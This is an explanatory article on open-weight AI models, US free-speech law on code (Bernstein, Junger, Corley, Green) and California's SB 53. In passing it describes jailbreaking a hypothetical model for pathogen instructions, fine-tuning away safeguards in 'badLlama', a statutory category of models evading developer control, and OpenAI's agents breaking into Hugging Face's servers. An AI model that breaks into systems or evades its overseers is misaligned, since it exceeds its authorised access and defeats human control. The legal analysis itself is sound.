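# Open-Weight AI Models, Free Speech Law and the Reach of AI Safety Rules

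## What open-weight release is, and how AI laws try to avoid free-speech challenges

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have released models this way, while Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private and sells access to the models over the internet. In the United States, the First Amendment protects speech from government restriction, so a law that stops someone from publishing a file is easier to challenge as censorship than a law about how a company guards its servers. California and New York, the states with the best-known laws on advanced AI, have relied on safety plans, disclosure and incident reports, and neither has banned publication. Much of the argument over AI safety law is now about what such laws can do once a model is on thousands of private machines.

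### What weights are

A model uses arithmetic to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. A simple model might take two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and compute w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ and w₂ are its weights. During training, a program runs many examples through the model, measures the error between each output and the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. A large language model has billions of weights, and most of what it can do depends on their values.

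Publishing weights is different from publishing source code, the text of a program as people write and read it. Anyone with the source code of ordinary software can have a computer translate it into machine instructions and run the program. The source code of an AI model, without the weights, yields only an untrained network. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, compare the code to a building's blueprint and the weights to the furniture that determines how people use the building. A research paper gives a would-be user even less, since the reader has to collect data and pay for the training. Someone who downloads the weights gets the result of the training and needs only a program to run them and a large enough computer.

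People can read papers and source code, but nobody reads model weights in that sense. The Lawfare article *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, by several legal scholars, notes that leading researchers needed months and a great deal of computing to begin interpreting a single medium-sized model.

"Open-weight" is narrower than "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. The weights matter most for safety because users need them for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data, at a small part of the original cost. Another Lawfare article gives the example of an engineer retraining a general model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics until it writes in his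 style. Fine-tuning also produced "badLlama", a version of Meta's Llama model without the safeguards that keep it from helping with serious harm.

### One model, two routes

Suppose a company trains a model named Larch to refuse requests for help with weapons. A month after launch, a researcher finds a prompt that gets past the refusals and produces detailed instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen.

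If Larch is a hosted model, users reach it only through the company's servers. The company can search its logs for people who used the trick, ban their accounts and report them to the police. It can add a filter that afternoon, retrain the model over the following week, and replace the old weights, so that every user gets the corrected version at once. If all of that fails, it can switch Larch off. In 2026, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

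If the company published Larch's weights instead, it would have no logs, because the model would run on other people's machines. It could publish a corrected Larch 1.1, but nobody would have to install it. It could take the files off Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but people who already had copies could pass them on. (Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.) The company could sue someone who broke the licence, if it could find them. A stranger might also have used fine-tuning to remove the refusals entirely and uploaded the result under another name. NTIA, the federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications, said in its 2024 report on open weights that a developer that publishes its weights gives up both control over end users and the ability to see what they do.

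In some respects the difference is one of degree, because people also get around the safeguards of hosted models, with clever prompts or through the fine-tuning services that some companies sell. Publishing a model's weights also has benefits that a hosted service cannot easily match. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to anyone. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its investigation, because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified the forensic work as an attack. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) posted argues more broadly that open-weight models give Americans more control over the technology they rely on.

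Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, for good or ill. A regulator who discovers a problem with the hosted version of Larch can order a fix. With the published version, the last effective moment to act is just before publication, which is when American free-speech law restricts the government most.

### The free-speech tests

The First Amendment generally binds only the government, so no constitutional question arises if Hugging Face removes a model on its own initiative or a company keeps its weights private. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), a guide for members of Congress, sets out at length the series of questions courts work through when the government does step in.

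**Speech or conduct.** Writing a cookbook is speech, while running a restaurant kitchen is conduct. A hygiene rule for kitchens normally needs only a rational basis, the easiest test for a government to meet. Some conduct, such as burning a flag at a protest, counts as expression. Courts are more likely to see an act that way if the person means to convey a particular message and onlookers would probably understand it. A rule about conduct can be valid even if it incidentally burdens speech. For example, a city may close an unsanitary building under its general health code even though the tenant sells books there.

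A content-neutral law burdens expression for reasons unrelated to what the expression says. A state's ban on all outdoor fires in a dry summer, an example from the Lawfare article on safety laws, is content-neutral even though it stops protesters from burning an effigy of the governor. A ban on burning only effigies of the governor would be content-based.

**Two levels of scrutiny.** A content-based rule usually faces strict scrutiny, which laws rarely survive. The government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A content-neutral rule usually faces intermediate scrutiny. The government must show an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the rule must not burden speech much more than that interest requires, though it need not be the least restrictive method. The general fire ban would very likely pass intermediate scrutiny, and the effigy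 ban would very likely fail strict scrutiny.

**Prior restraint.** A prior restraint is a government order or licence requirement that stops expression before publication, whereas most laws that touch speech punish people afterwards. For example, a town might let a newspaper print only after an official has approved the issue. England licensed its printers in roughly this way until 1695, and the American founders had that system in mind. CECC's *Freedom of Expression in the United States*, a page from a US government commission on China, quotes the Supreme Court's formula: any such system comes to the Court "bearing a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity". The presumption is not a flat prohibition. FindLaw's *Prior Restraint and the First Amendment* explains that the Court lets states license some businesses for health or safety reasons unrelated to suppressing speech.

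A rule requiring developers to get a permit before publishing weights would look a lot like a prior restraint if weights are speech, and like an ordinary safety licence if they are not.

### Laws built around the objection

Legislators can avoid most of the free-speech dispute by regulating conduct or requiring factual disclosure instead of restricting publication. A law drafted this way to survive a free-speech challenge is speech-cautious. Such laws typically draw on four kinds of duty. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of California's SB 53, which was enacted in September 2025 and includes examples of the first three.

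- *Security during training.* SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which must cover how they protect "unreleased model weights" from theft or tampering. Locking a server is conduct, and the duty silences no one, since a developer that wants to publish still can. (By the same token, the protection ends when the developer uploads the files.)
- *Published safety plans.* The same framework must describe how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. This does compel speech, but it adds information and blocks none, and courts have often gone easier on required factual statements by businesses.
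- *Incident reports.* A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The report goes to officials and describes something that has already happened, so it holds up no publication.
- *Rules for hosts.* Any company with servers can offer published weights to customers, and Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among those that do. A law could make such hosts watch for misuse or cut off abusers. It would regulate a commercial service and leave everyone free to publish and download the files.

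Rules for hosts are the only duty on this list that still applies after the weights are released. They reach further than one might expect because, according to NTIA, large and heavily used models are more likely than small ones to run in commercial data centres. But host rules don't apply to people who run the model on their own hardware.

Disclosure requirements are the legally weakest part of the design. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three possible standards for laws that make companies speak: strict scrutiny by default, a form of intermediate scrutiny for commercial speech, and a lenient test for disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. Courts disagree about which disclosures qualify for the lenient test. The federal appeals court that covers California blocked a state law that made online services report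 on risks to children, partly because the reports required businesses to offer opinions about what was harmful. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, which seem closer to opinion than a list of training data would be. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts, tie them to the product, and avoid forcing companies to adopt the government's view of a contested issue.

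The design of these laws does not show that lawmakers chose it out of concern about the First Amendment. SB 53's legislative findings cover transparency and sparing smaller companies, but not free speech. The governor's 2024 veto of California's SB 1047, an earlier bill that would in practice have blocked some open releases, also has more than one possible explanation.

### What counts as catastrophic

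These laws aim at a narrow class of harm. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its release, will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. (A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations.) The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

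- it gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute requires both a certain scale of harm and a certain type of conduct, although Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) lists them as if any one were enough. If a model helps a group make a nerve agent that injures 60 people, it falls within the definition, but a model that helps write a phishing email that empties one pensioner's account falls far outside it. The statute also excludes information that people could already find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

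The statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which plainly includes publishing weights. So California's legislature recognised open release as a possible route to catastrophe. It required a published report for such releases but created no power to stop them.

### Two questions

Commentators disagree about how strong the free-speech objection to regulating model weights is. The Lawfare article on safety laws argues that it is weak, because no person writes weights or can read them, and a safety rule would restrict them for what they do. Another Lawfare contributor argues that language models are themselves pure speech, so restrictions on them deserve strict scrutiny. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the matter unclear and would build free-speech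 protections into any licensing scheme regardless. The closest precedents concern computer code, beginning with *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a 1990s dispute over encryption software.

How much is lost by leaving published weights out of a law depends on coverage, the share of routes to catastrophic harm that the law can act on, and on how good the published models are. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capability. If that gap holds, a dangerous hacking capability that a company keeps behind a monitored service in January could be available for download by summer. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and a US publication rule would not bind the laboratories that make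 them even if US courts upheld it, so some of the loss would occur regardless of the First Amendment.

The size of the loss also depends on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. NTIA found this hard to measure in 2024 because researchers mostly study models that are already released, and it warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after release. That is a problem for a government that must justify a prior restraint before release.

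## Bernstein v. Department of Justice: encryption code and the licence to publish

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program a few pages long. The department answered that the program was a munition and that he needed an export licence. He sued in 1995, and the case lasted eight years. It produced the first ruling that source code is speech under the First Amendment, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. An appeals panel then explained in detail why requiring a licence to publish software can be unconstitutional. The same appeals court later withdrew that opinion, so the case settles less than people often suppose.

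### Snuffle and the export licence

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government gathers intelligence by intercepting foreign messages, and in the 1990s it used export controls to slow the spread of strong encryption. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) covered encryption software along with weapons.

Bernstein built his encryption method, Snuffle, around a one-way hash function, which turns any input into a short output from which nobody can work back to the input. On appeal, *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, Bright and Nelson, 1999) treated Snuffle as partly a political argument. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which were widely available. Bernstein thought this was absurd, and Snuffle showed how easily a programmer could turn a hash function into an encryption system.

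He described the method in an academic paper with equations, in source code in the programming language C that took up fewer than four printed pages, and later in English instructions that translated the source code more or less word for word. The source code left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one and compiled the program into object code, the machine instructions that a computer runs.

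*Daniel J. Bernstein vs. United States Department of State* (1997), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records that in August 1992 the State Department described the code as a "stand-alone cryptographic algorithm which is not incorporated into a finished software product". The department also wanted Bernstein to get a licence for the paper and the English instructions. It dropped this demand for the paper in June 1995, four months after he sued.

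### The district court rulings of 1996 and 1997

The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she refused to dismiss the suit, holding that source code was speech and that he therefore had a plausible First Amendment claim. In December she held that ITAR's licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint, but rejected most of his other arguments, including that ITAR as a whole was too broad and that its definition of "export" was too vague.

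President Clinton had already moved civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department in November 1996. Commerce's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern ordinary commercial exports. Clinton's order said that the government must control encryption software for its "functional capacity, rather than because of any informational value". Bernstein's lawyers later portrayed the Commerce rules as a reaction to Patel's ruling. The Department of Justice's *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2002) denied this, pointing out that the President had announced the move three weeks before she ruled, and said that the new rules kept "largely the same export licensing policy".

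Under the Commerce rules, an exporter of ordinary software could rely on exceptions for programs that were publicly available, came from fundamental research or were already on sale abroad, but none of these exceptions applied to encryption software. The rules also counted putting encryption software on a website as an export, unless the person took adequate precautions against transfers out of the country. In practice, anyone who wanted to post encryption code on the open internet needed a licence.

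Encryption source code needed a licence on a floppy disk but not in a printed book. Patel called the note that made this distinction "intriguing if somewhat baffling". The Commerce Department also reserved the right to control printed code that a scanner could easily read.

On 25 August 1997 Patel held that the Commerce rules were also a prior restraint. She ordered the government not to enforce them against Bernstein or against anyone who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. According to an index of the filings kept by EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group with lawyers on the case), Patel soon narrowed the order to let Bernstein post only Snuffle and its updates during the appeal. On 22 September the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, suspended what remained of the order without giving reasons.

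### The Ninth Circuit panel's reasoning

On 6 May 1999, the panel upheld Patel's judgment. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote the opinion, Judge Myron Bright joined it, and Judge Thomas Nelson dissented.

**Whether Bernstein could attack the whole system.** A facial challenge asks a court to strike down a rule as written, not just one use of it. In licensing cases, a person bringing one doesn't have to apply for a licence first, and can win even if the government could have stopped him under a better rule.

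The leading case is *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), in which a newspaper challenged a city's permit requirement for newspaper boxes. The mayor could refuse a permit as "not in the public interest". The Supreme Court allowed a facial challenge because a publisher who needs an official's goodwill may censor itself, and because it is hard to tell whether a refusal was punishment for the publisher's views. Under *Lakewood*, a challenger has to show that the official has substantial power to discriminate by content or viewpoint, and that the licence is connected closely enough to expression to create a real risk of censorship.

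Commerce officials could refuse a licence whenever an export was inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and they had no more specific guidance. An official could have refused a professor's application because the professor had criticised the department, and cited "foreign policy" as the reason. Nobody could have shown that the official had broken the rule. The government promised that officials would not discriminate by content, but Fletcher and colleagues gave the promise no weight, because the *Lakewood* rule exists so that speakers need not depend on an official's good faith. There was also some evidence of self-censorship. Vendors claimed in a 1996 National Research Council report that they had an incentive to keep their complaints about export controls private.

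The panel found the connection to expression harder to decide. It relied heavily on statements from cryptographers and programmers, who explained that they use source code to share ideas with each other. Harold Abelson, a professor at MIT, gave the example of square roots. A definition tells a reader what a square root is but not how to find one. An ancient method finds it by starting with a guess, averaging the guess with the number divided by the guess, and repeating with the result. To find the square root of 9, a person who starts with 1 gets 5, then 3.4, then about 3.02. Abelson wrote the method as a short computer program, and someone who knows the programming language can learn the method by reading it.

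The majority compared source code to a mathematician's equations or an economist's graphs. Cryptographers can describe an algorithm in English, but the details matter, and code states them exactly. Other researchers can compile the code and test whether the method is secure. The government offered no evidence to dispute that cryptographers used source code this way.

The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can make a computer do something without telling the user anything. The majority replied that a computer cannot run source code until someone compiles it, and that people write source code partly for other people to read. More importantly, the majority thought the government's argument would remove protection from any expression with the slightest practical function. For example, it said, computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and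 that should not let the government license speech.

The government also compared its rules to laws that apply to everyone and only occasionally affect speech. A city could use building permits against a newspaper that wants a new printing plant, but it would rarely get the chance. The encryption rules were different because Commerce officials routinely reviewed scientific code. All three judges agreed that the government's motive didn't matter at this stage. Even a content-neutral licensing system can be a prior restraint.

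**Missing safeguards.** A licensing system can sometimes survive if it limits officials tightly. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film-censorship case, the Supreme Court set out three safeguards:

- officials may hold up the speech only for a short, specified time;
- the speaker can get a prompt decision from a court;
- the censor has to go to court to suppress the speech, and has to prove its case there.

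The Commerce rules gave officials 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but set no time limit after a referral. An applicant who was refused could appeal within the department, which only had to answer "within a reasonable time". The rules did not allow any appeal to a court.

That was enough for the majority, which did not decide whether the government also had to go to court itself. Supreme Court justices had disagreed about whether that safeguard applies to every licensing system.

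Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow. The majority did not hold that all software is expressive, and it thought that much of it surely is not. It also did not decide whether the export rules were content-based, and so whether strict or intermediate scrutiny would apply. A government can sometimes justify a prior restraint by proving that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, but the government did not claim that publishing Snuffle would do so.

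### The dissent

Judge Nelson accepted that source code is sometimes speech, including when Bernstein used it to teach. But he thought most people want encryption code to encrypt messages, and that few can read it and fewer want to discuss it. He compared source code to the parts of a machine, and compiling it to flipping a switch. On this view, exporting source code is usually conduct. The Commerce rules covered encryption hardware as well as software, so he did not think they singled out expression.

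Nelson supported this argument with the distinction between paper and disk. If the government had wanted to suppress Bernstein's ideas, it would have controlled the book. It controlled the disk because a disk lets someone else run the program with little effort. I find this persuasive as an explanation of the government's motive, but the majority replied, with good reason, that motive did not matter when officials could refuse a licence for almost any reason. Nelson would have sent the case back so that Bernstein could argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to him.

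Bright joined the majority because programmers communicate through source code, but he wrote separately that Nelson's dissent made a valid point about the code's functional side. He suggested that the Supreme Court might want to take the case.

### What the panel left open about object code

Commentators report this part of the ruling differently, partly because the majority dealt with object code twice. On the constitutional question, Fletcher's majority opinion expressly took no position on whether object code is close enough to expression for the prior restraint rules to apply. Snuffle did not involve object code, and neither side gave the court evidence of how cryptographers might use it to communicate.

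The majority also considered how much of the Commerce rules to strike down. Patel's judgment covered encryption software in general, including object code, and the government asked the panel to narrow it. The majority assumed that Commerce would have controlled object code even if it could not control source code. But the rules used the same definitions for both, and the panel would have had to rewrite them line by line to separate the two. The majority said courts have no power to do this and left Patel's judgment as it was.

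The ruling would have stopped the government from applying these rules to object code that Bernstein published. The panel did not decide whether object code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and Commerce could have written a new rule for object code alone.

### How the case ended

The day after the ruling, the Justice Department told the public to keep complying with the export rules, according to *Bernstein v. United States*, the list of filings on Bernstein's website. In June 1999 the government asked for a rehearing before a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges. A majority of the court's eligible active judges voted for it, and Chief Judge Hug's order of 30 September granted the request and withdrew the panel's opinion (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*).

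On 14 January 2000 Commerce issued new rules that loosened its control of open-source encryption, and twelve days later the court cancelled the rehearing. Both sides then advised the judges to send the case back to Patel. Bernstein's lawyer, Cohn (2000), wrote in *Letter Brief* that the new rules did "not appear to affect" Bernstein's scientific work. (EFF (2000) quoted the sentence in a press release that day without the word "not", reversing its meaning.) The concession mattered because people generally cannot challenge a rule that does not affect them.

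Bernstein filed a new complaint in January 2002. His lawyers had already objected that researchers who published source code electronically had to notify both the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, while those who published it on paper did not. *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly* (McCullagh, 2003) reported that Bernstein's lawyers also accused the government of repeatedly changing the rules to derail the case.

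At a hearing in October 2002 the government's lawyer, Anthony Coppolino, backed away from several of the requirements. He said officials did not want an email every time researchers at a conference changed an algorithm. He also said commercial book publishers did not need licences, and neither did people who published assembly language, a notation close to machine instructions. Patel relied on these assurances and ended the case without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) quotes her as saying Bernstein could return if there was "a concrete threat of enforcement" against him.

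Some later accounts say that the parties settled, but the court filings do not support this. Bernstein's list shows both sides filing competing motions and objecting to each other's evidence until September 2002, and it contains no settlement. Bernstein and McCullagh both describe a dismissal, while the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse describes a judgment for the government on 8 July 2003 because Bernstein lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to sue. The labels probably differ because the government had asked for dismissal or, failing that, summary judgment, as the title of the Department of Justice's *Defendants' Reply to Plaintiff's Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2002) shows. McCullagh dated the ending to 15 October 2003, but that was the day of Bernstein's press release, so the ruling more likely came in July. Patel ended the suit in the government's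 favour, and Bernstein won no final order against the export rules.

### What authority a withdrawn opinion has

Because the *Bernstein* opinion was withdrawn, it does not bind later Ninth Circuit panels or the federal trial courts in the circuit, which includes California, as a published panel opinion normally would. If California required a licence to publish model weights, a federal judge in San Francisco could follow *Bernstein*, ignore it or disagree with it. A lawyer could still cite the panel's reasoning as an argument if she told the court that the opinion had been withdrawn. The vote to rehear the case shows only that a majority of the judges wanted to consider the question again, not that they thought the panel was wrong.

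Patel's own opinions remain published, and the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* calls her 1997 ruling the leading case on encryption and free speech. But a trial judge's opinion does not bind other judges, and hers concerned rules the government has since replaced. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, and never withdrew that opinion.

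*Lakewood* and *Freedman* are much stronger authority than *Bernstein* because they are Supreme Court decisions, which bind every court in the country. If weights are speech, a vague licensing rule for them would be vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge even without *Bernstein*.

### Snuffle and a weights file

The panel's reasoning depended on facts about Snuffle that are mostly different for a large model's weights.

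| | Snuffle source code | Weights of a large model |
|---|---|---|
| Who made it | Bernstein wrote the lines himself | A training program set the numbers, using data and methods that people chose |
| Who reads it | Cryptographers and programmers | Nobody reads the numbers as text, though researchers analyse them with computers |
| Length on paper | Fewer than four pages | About 10 million pages for 10 billion weights, at 1,000 numbers a page |
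| What a user needs | A hash function and a compiler | A standard program and a large enough computer |

Weights look more like object code than source code, since people distribute them mainly for computers to use. The comparison is imperfect, because weights are not instructions and do nothing without a separate program to run them. Still, a court that followed *Bernstein* closely would find that the majority had declined to decide the nearest question, which concerned object code.

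A developer's best argument from *Bernstein* is probably that published weights let outside researchers test the developer's claims about a model, which a research paper alone does not. The majority valued source code partly because other cryptographers could similarly compile it and test the method. The developer would need evidence that researchers use weights to communicate, like the statements Bernstein collected from cryptographers. Without it, Nelson's argument that most people just want to use the product would be much stronger for weights than it was for Snuffle.

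The distinction between paper and disk also works differently for model weights. Bernstein could put his whole program in a book, but nobody can usefully print a large model, so a rule on electronic files would in effect cover every way of publishing the weights. The government could still let the developer publish the paper, the source code and any description of the model. If weights are not expression, leaving those options open would help the government show that it was regulating what the file does. It would help much less if weights are expression, because the majority held that having other ways to make the same point does not excuse a licensing system.

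Some defects in the export rules had nothing to do with the nature of code, and a legislature could avoid them. Suppose Congress required a permit to publish Larch, the imaginary model from the previous section. The law could let officials refuse a permit only if tests showed that Larch gave expert-level help in making a pathogen. It could also require a decision within 30 days and make the agency prove its case in court before blocking the release. Such a law would answer the panel's objections about discretion and delay. A court might still strike it down, since the panel never decided what level of scrutiny a well-designed licensing law would face.

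The government would also have to decide what harm it would try to prove. Encryption makes interception harder in general, and officials never claimed that four pages of Snuffle would cause an immediate disaster. With Larch, they might have a specific test result to show a judge. But the national security exception requires proof that publication itself would cause the harm, so the developer would ask how much Larch adds to what people can already get from other models.

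## Universal City Studios v. Corley: code restricted for what it does

Within two and a half years of the *Bernstein* panel's ruling, two other federal appeals courts agreed that code can be speech but left the government more room to restrict it. The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) told judges to consider what a program does when they weigh the government's reasons for a rule. The Second Circuit's *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001) upheld an order barring a magazine publisher from posting a program that unlocked DVDs. *Corley* binds the federal trial courts in New York.

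### Junger v. Daley

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In 1997 he asked the Commerce Department how it classified his materials. Officials replied that the export rules covered four of his five programs. He could export the first chapter of his textbook on paper without a licence, but he would need one for an electronic copy that contained the code.

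The trial judge ruled against Junger because he thought the function of source code overshadowed anything it expressed. The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in April 2000. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. The judges said a program's function did not remove free speech protection, but did matter when a court weighed the government's interest in regulating the code. National security could then outweigh free speech, but the government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural", and that the rule would reduce them directly.

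The judges did not do this weighing themselves. The evidence did not settle the matter, and the Commerce Department had changed its rules in January 2000, so they sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether Junger could still challenge the rules as written.

### The DVD program

Film studios began selling movies on DVD in 1997 and encrypted them with a system called CSS. Only licensed players had the keys. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, worked with two people he had met online to extract the keys from a licensed player, and wrote a program called DeCSS. The trial evidence suggested that he wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, an operating system that had no licensed player. But anyone could also use DeCSS to make an unencrypted copy of a film and send it to others.

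Eric Corley published *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*, a magazine about weaknesses in computer security. In November 1999 he posted an article about the program DeCSS on the magazine's website. The article ended with the program's source code and object code, and it linked to other sites that had the program. He testified that leaving out the code would have been like "printing a story about a picture and not printing the picture".

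Congress had passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) the year before. The act bans breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, and it separately bans distributing tools for breaking them. Nobody may offer the public a technology that meets any one of three conditions:

- its makers designed it primarily to get around a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work;
- it has only limited commercially significant uses apart from that;
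- the person offering it markets it for that purpose.

Eight studios sued Corley in January 2000. Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered him to take DeCSS down while the case went on. Corley obeyed but kept linking to other sites that had it, calling this "electronic civil disobedience". After a trial, Kaplan permanently barred him from posting DeCSS and from trying to spread it by knowingly linking to sites that had it.

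### Speech and function in the same program

On appeal, the judges first agreed with Corley that code can be speech. A novel written in 1s and 0s would still be a novel, they said, and experienced programmers can read object code. Instructions count as speech if they convey information that a human can understand, even if a computer is meant to carry them out. The judges went further than the *Bernstein* panel, which had taken no position on object code.

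Corley's lawyers then argued that code deserves the same protection as a recipe or a blueprint. The Second Circuit disagreed, because a cook has to read a recipe, understand it and do the cooking, whereas anyone can run DeCSS with one click, without understanding the code. The *Bernstein* majority had given weight to the need for a person to compile source code before it runs, but the Second Circuit thought that such a brief human step did not turn a program into pure speech.

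The Second Circuit treated DeCSS as partly speech and partly not. It held that the DMCA's ban was content-neutral because it restricted the program only for its ability to make a computer decrypt a DVD. The judges compared the ban to one on selling skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would be content-neutral even if some of the keys had slogans on them.

Kaplan had already answered the objection that the law should punish the user of a program and not its publisher, since a program harms nobody until someone chooses to use it. He reasoned that once a program for breaking digital locks is on the internet, somebody will use it, and everyone who receives it can pass on a perfect copy. A copyright owner used to be able to trace pirated books to a printing press and shut it down, but that doesn't work when every recipient can make more copies.

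### The O'Brien test

The intermediate scrutiny that courts apply to content-neutral rules like this one comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about burning a draft card.

The judges found the government's interest in protecting copyrighted films from unauthorised access plainly substantial. They also found it unrelated to suppressing expression, since the order applied to DeCSS whether or not the code conveyed anything to a human reader.

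The burden on speech was harder to assess. Congress could have punished people who broke into DVDs and left publishers like Corley alone. But a content-neutral rule does not have to be the least restrictive option, and Corley had not proposed any narrower way to stop the program from spreading worldwide. Outside groups suggested copy-limiting technology like that in digital audio recorders. The judges rejected this partly because Corley had offered no evidence at trial that it would work for DVDs.

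Kaplan had only indirect evidence that DeCSS increased piracy, such as a sharp rise in advertisements for pirated DVDs after its release. He also knew the program was already widely available, and he justified the order partly as a warning to others. A court that strictly applied *Junger*'s requirement of "real" harms might have asked for stronger evidence.

Links were harder to restrict because a linked site may also contain lawful material. Kaplan required clear and convincing evidence that Corley knew DeCSS was on the other site, knew that nobody could lawfully offer it, and linked to it in order to spread it. The appeals judges upheld this part of the order without deciding whether the First Amendment required a test that strict. They said any ruling would either restrict some communication or allow some unlawful decryption, and that Congress should choose between the two.

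### Why the order survived as a prior restraint

The appeals judges upheld the order without separately discussing prior restraint, so the reasoning on that issue is Kaplan's. He assumed that his order was a prior restraint but concluded that it was permissible. He reasoned that the classic cases, such as the government's attempt to stop newspapers publishing the Pentagon Papers, involved speech about public affairs, while DeCSS was mainly a tool. He also reasoned that Corley could never have paid for the damage if the studios had needed to wait and sue him afterwards.

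Kaplan also relied on having held a full trial. A prior restraint is dangerous mainly because it blocks speech before anyone has properly decided whether the law protects it, and a trial reduces that danger. This is a good reason for the permanent order, but it does not justify the preliminary one, which had already kept DeCSS off Corley's site for seven months.

The procedure was also very different from that in *Bernstein*, because Corley did not need an official's permission to publish. Congress had written the ban, and the studios had to go to court and prove that he had broken it.

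### Vartuli and Green

A year before *Corley*, the Second Circuit considered a program called Recurrence, which told users when to buy and sell currency futures, in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000). The sellers had not registered as trading advisers and argued that requiring registration was a prior restraint. They lost because they had told customers to follow the program "with no second-guessing". The judges thought that commands meant to be obeyed mechanically did not serve the purposes of free speech, even though they were in words.

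The *Corley* opinion distinguishes three audiences for a program. Communication with the computer is never protected, communication with the program's user sometimes is, and *Vartuli* did not address communication with other programmers.

In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, followed *Corley* in *Green v. United States Department of Justice* (Tatel, 2022). Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins, wanted to publish a book on security research that included code for bypassing digital locks. The government's lawyer conceded that the book would be legal, which ended Green's request for an immediate order protecting him. The other plaintiff, Andrew Huang, wanted to sell a device that would strip copy protection from video and to publish its code.

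Huang argued that the DMCA must be content-based, because officials have to read code to know whether the act covers it. The judges relied on a recent Supreme Court decision about billboards, which let a city treat signs differently depending on whether they advertised something on the same site, even though an official had to read each sign to find out. Similarly, officials could read code to learn what it did without regulating its message. The judges thought the DMCA "easily" survived intermediate scrutiny, but Huang had spent most of his brief on strict scrutiny and barely contested this point.

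Green and Huang then challenged the act as a whole and lost again in 2024. Mondaq's *DC Circuit Rejects First Amendment Challenge to the DMCA* reports that the court treated breaking a digital lock as conduct. Green and Huang had also objected to the Librarian of Congress's power to grant three-year exemptions from the ban on breaking locks, which is the closest the DMCA comes to a licensing system. The court held that this power was not a prior restraint, according to the Association of American Publishers, which filed a brief in the case.

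### Could the same reasoning cover model weights?

A court would first have to decide whether weights are speech at all. *Corley* helps developers a little, because the judges said it doesn't matter how hard a work is to understand, but they still required that some human could understand it. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights fail this requirement.

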